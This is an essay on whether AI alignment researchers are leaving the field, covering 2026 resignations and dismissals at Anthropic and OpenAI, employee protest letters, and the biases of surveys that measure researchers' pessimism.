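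The researchers here clearly acted because they doubted a method, and doing so required little sacrifice. They kept their employer and their subject, and much of what they knew about activations still applied. Anyone who disagreed with the decision could have looked for work at Anthropic, which continued to develop related techniques. A negative result that undermined interpretability as a whole would have been much harder to adjust to.

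### The resignations of 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 attracted far more attention than any of these moves, but he was not an alignment researcher. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that can improve itself and of gambling with people's lives.

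Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. That makes it easier to believe he was sincere, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. He told her that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety. He feared it would under pressure to race, so he distrusted the situation more than anything the company had done.

In November Coxon told the news agency AFP that he planned to work for a non-profit. He said he would like to do safety research but thought there was "not enough time for that". He considered the problem political and no longer technical, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). MIRI's leaders had reached a similar conclusion after years of trying to solve the technical problem, whereas Coxon had not yet tried. If people like him choose other work, fewer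 researchers could enter the alignment field, and records of departures would not show it.

Shaya Zarkesh left Anthropic at about the same time, after nearly two years, and he had not worked on alignment either. He had researched how to train models to use computers, then led a team that built research infrastructure. He writes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) that he had lost confidence that the world was better off because Anthropic existed. He thinks its staff have to believe the worst of competitors to justify racing them, and he did not notice how much he had reasoned this way himself until he left. He credits the company for its alignment research.

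More safety staff left OpenAI. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, left in July as the company merged safety with research. David Robinson left in the autumn. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* describes him as the leader of the Safety Systems team. He mainly worked on policy and on the documents in which OpenAI describes its models' risks.

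Robinson blamed OpenAI's culture and its approach to building AI for his departure, Kommersant reports. He also wrote that building much more capable systems would first require new science to ensure they make safe decisions. Of the explanations people gave for leaving in 2026, this comes closest to saying that alignment research is behind. But he concluded that OpenAI should wait for the science, and he did not call the research hopeless.

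### Protest from inside

Many more people protested without resigning. In July 2026 employees of AI companies began signing a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to control the speed of AI development. Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the letter had 1,386 signatures and guessed that this was 8% to 10% of the staff of the leading AI companies (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*).

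Her guess implies a total of roughly 14,000 to 17,000 employees. The 2025 count found only about 90 technical safety staff at the four largest American companies it covered, so even if that figure is several times too low, most of the signers must do other work. The letter shows that worry is common among people who build AI, but not how alignment researchers rate their own progress.

Hubinger, an alignment researcher, publicly agreed with Coxon after Coxon resigned, but stayed in his own job. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes him as adding that Anthropic was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*,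 points out that earlier resignations had not drawn such public support from key staff who remained.

Protest from inside a company works partly because staff could leave. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that companies listen partly because they fear losing staff they can't replace. Sukheja, in *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses the same pressure on competitors by asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices made them choose it.

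Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three had been pushing for ways to keep AI systems' reasoning visible to human monitors. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, an outside group that tests AI systems. He said that talking to METR was his job (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reprints his statement). All three said they received no written explanation.

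OpenAI's research leaders answered that an investigation had found violations of clear rules on sensitive information, and that the decision was "not about raising safety concerns" (full statement in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'*, 2026). The company suspected the researchers of leaking details of its model designs, and its security staff found that some of them had used disappearing messages with an outside researcher, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Outsiders can't tell from this who is right, because disappearing messages are compatible with both a leak and ordinary caution.

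Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they have probably made speaking up look more dangerous to the remaining employees, as the three researchers feared. If they are right, employees who disagree with OpenAI in the future may resign quietly, and their disagreement will be harder to count than signatures.

Anthropic, by contrast, has moved employees into safety work. In November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that it had reassigned dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment and was moving over 100 more. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the delay. Staff pressure may have contributed, but no public evidence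 establishes that it did.

### What researchers tell surveys

Some alignment researchers were already pessimistic before these events. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent a short survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, at organisations he chose from his own knowledge of the field. Only 44 replied. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that the future would lose most of its value because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended.

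AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed more than 100 alignment researchers in early 2024. Few agreed that current research was on track to solve alignment before AI reached general human ability. The company recruited volunteers through online forums and personal contacts, so there is no meaningful response rate.

Such a result can be heavily distorted by who chooses to respond. Suppose half of 1,000 researchers think the field is off track. If 40% of them answer a survey and only 20% of the others do, 200 of the 300 replies, or 67%, will be pessimistic. A survey could also understate pessimism if the most discouraged people had already left the field, as may have happened before the 1990 survey of neural-network researchers.

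A researcher can also think the field is behind without planning to leave it. Many alignment researchers entered because they thought too few people were working on the problem, and bad news about progress might make them more determined. Hubinger, for example, has worked on alignment since at least 2020, though his public statements would put him among the pessimists in either survey.

Nobody seems to have published a survey since then of whether a representative group of alignment researchers expect to leave, let alone a follow-up on whether they did. Alumni surveys from training programmes record current jobs but miss researchers who entered the field by other routes.

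### Departures nobody counts

Public resignations are a poor guide to the total number of departures, because most people who change jobs have no reason to announce it as a protest. They may want a reference, or have less to say than Coxon. Staff directories don't show whether a researcher left because they concluded that alignment is hopeless or because they wanted to live nearer their parents.

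Rapid growth makes such departures even harder to see. Sukheja writes that Anthropic had about 1,000 employees in November 2024 and has reported around 5,300 in its share-sale documents. Zarkesh says that few people leave, which may be true, but the company could have lost several hundred in that time without a visible dip in headcount.

The transfers of late 2026 could hide losses from alignment teams in the same way. If a team of 40 lost its 15 most experienced members and its company moved in 100 people from other work, the team would be about three times as large but might be worse at supervising newcomers.

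After Anthropic's sale of shares in November, it will also be impossible to tell why early employees leave unless somebody asks them. The company ended its first day of trading worth $1.3 trillion, so many of them will be able to afford to stop working once they are allowed to sell their shares. Some may leave because they are rich, and others because they have doubts that they could not previously afford to act on.
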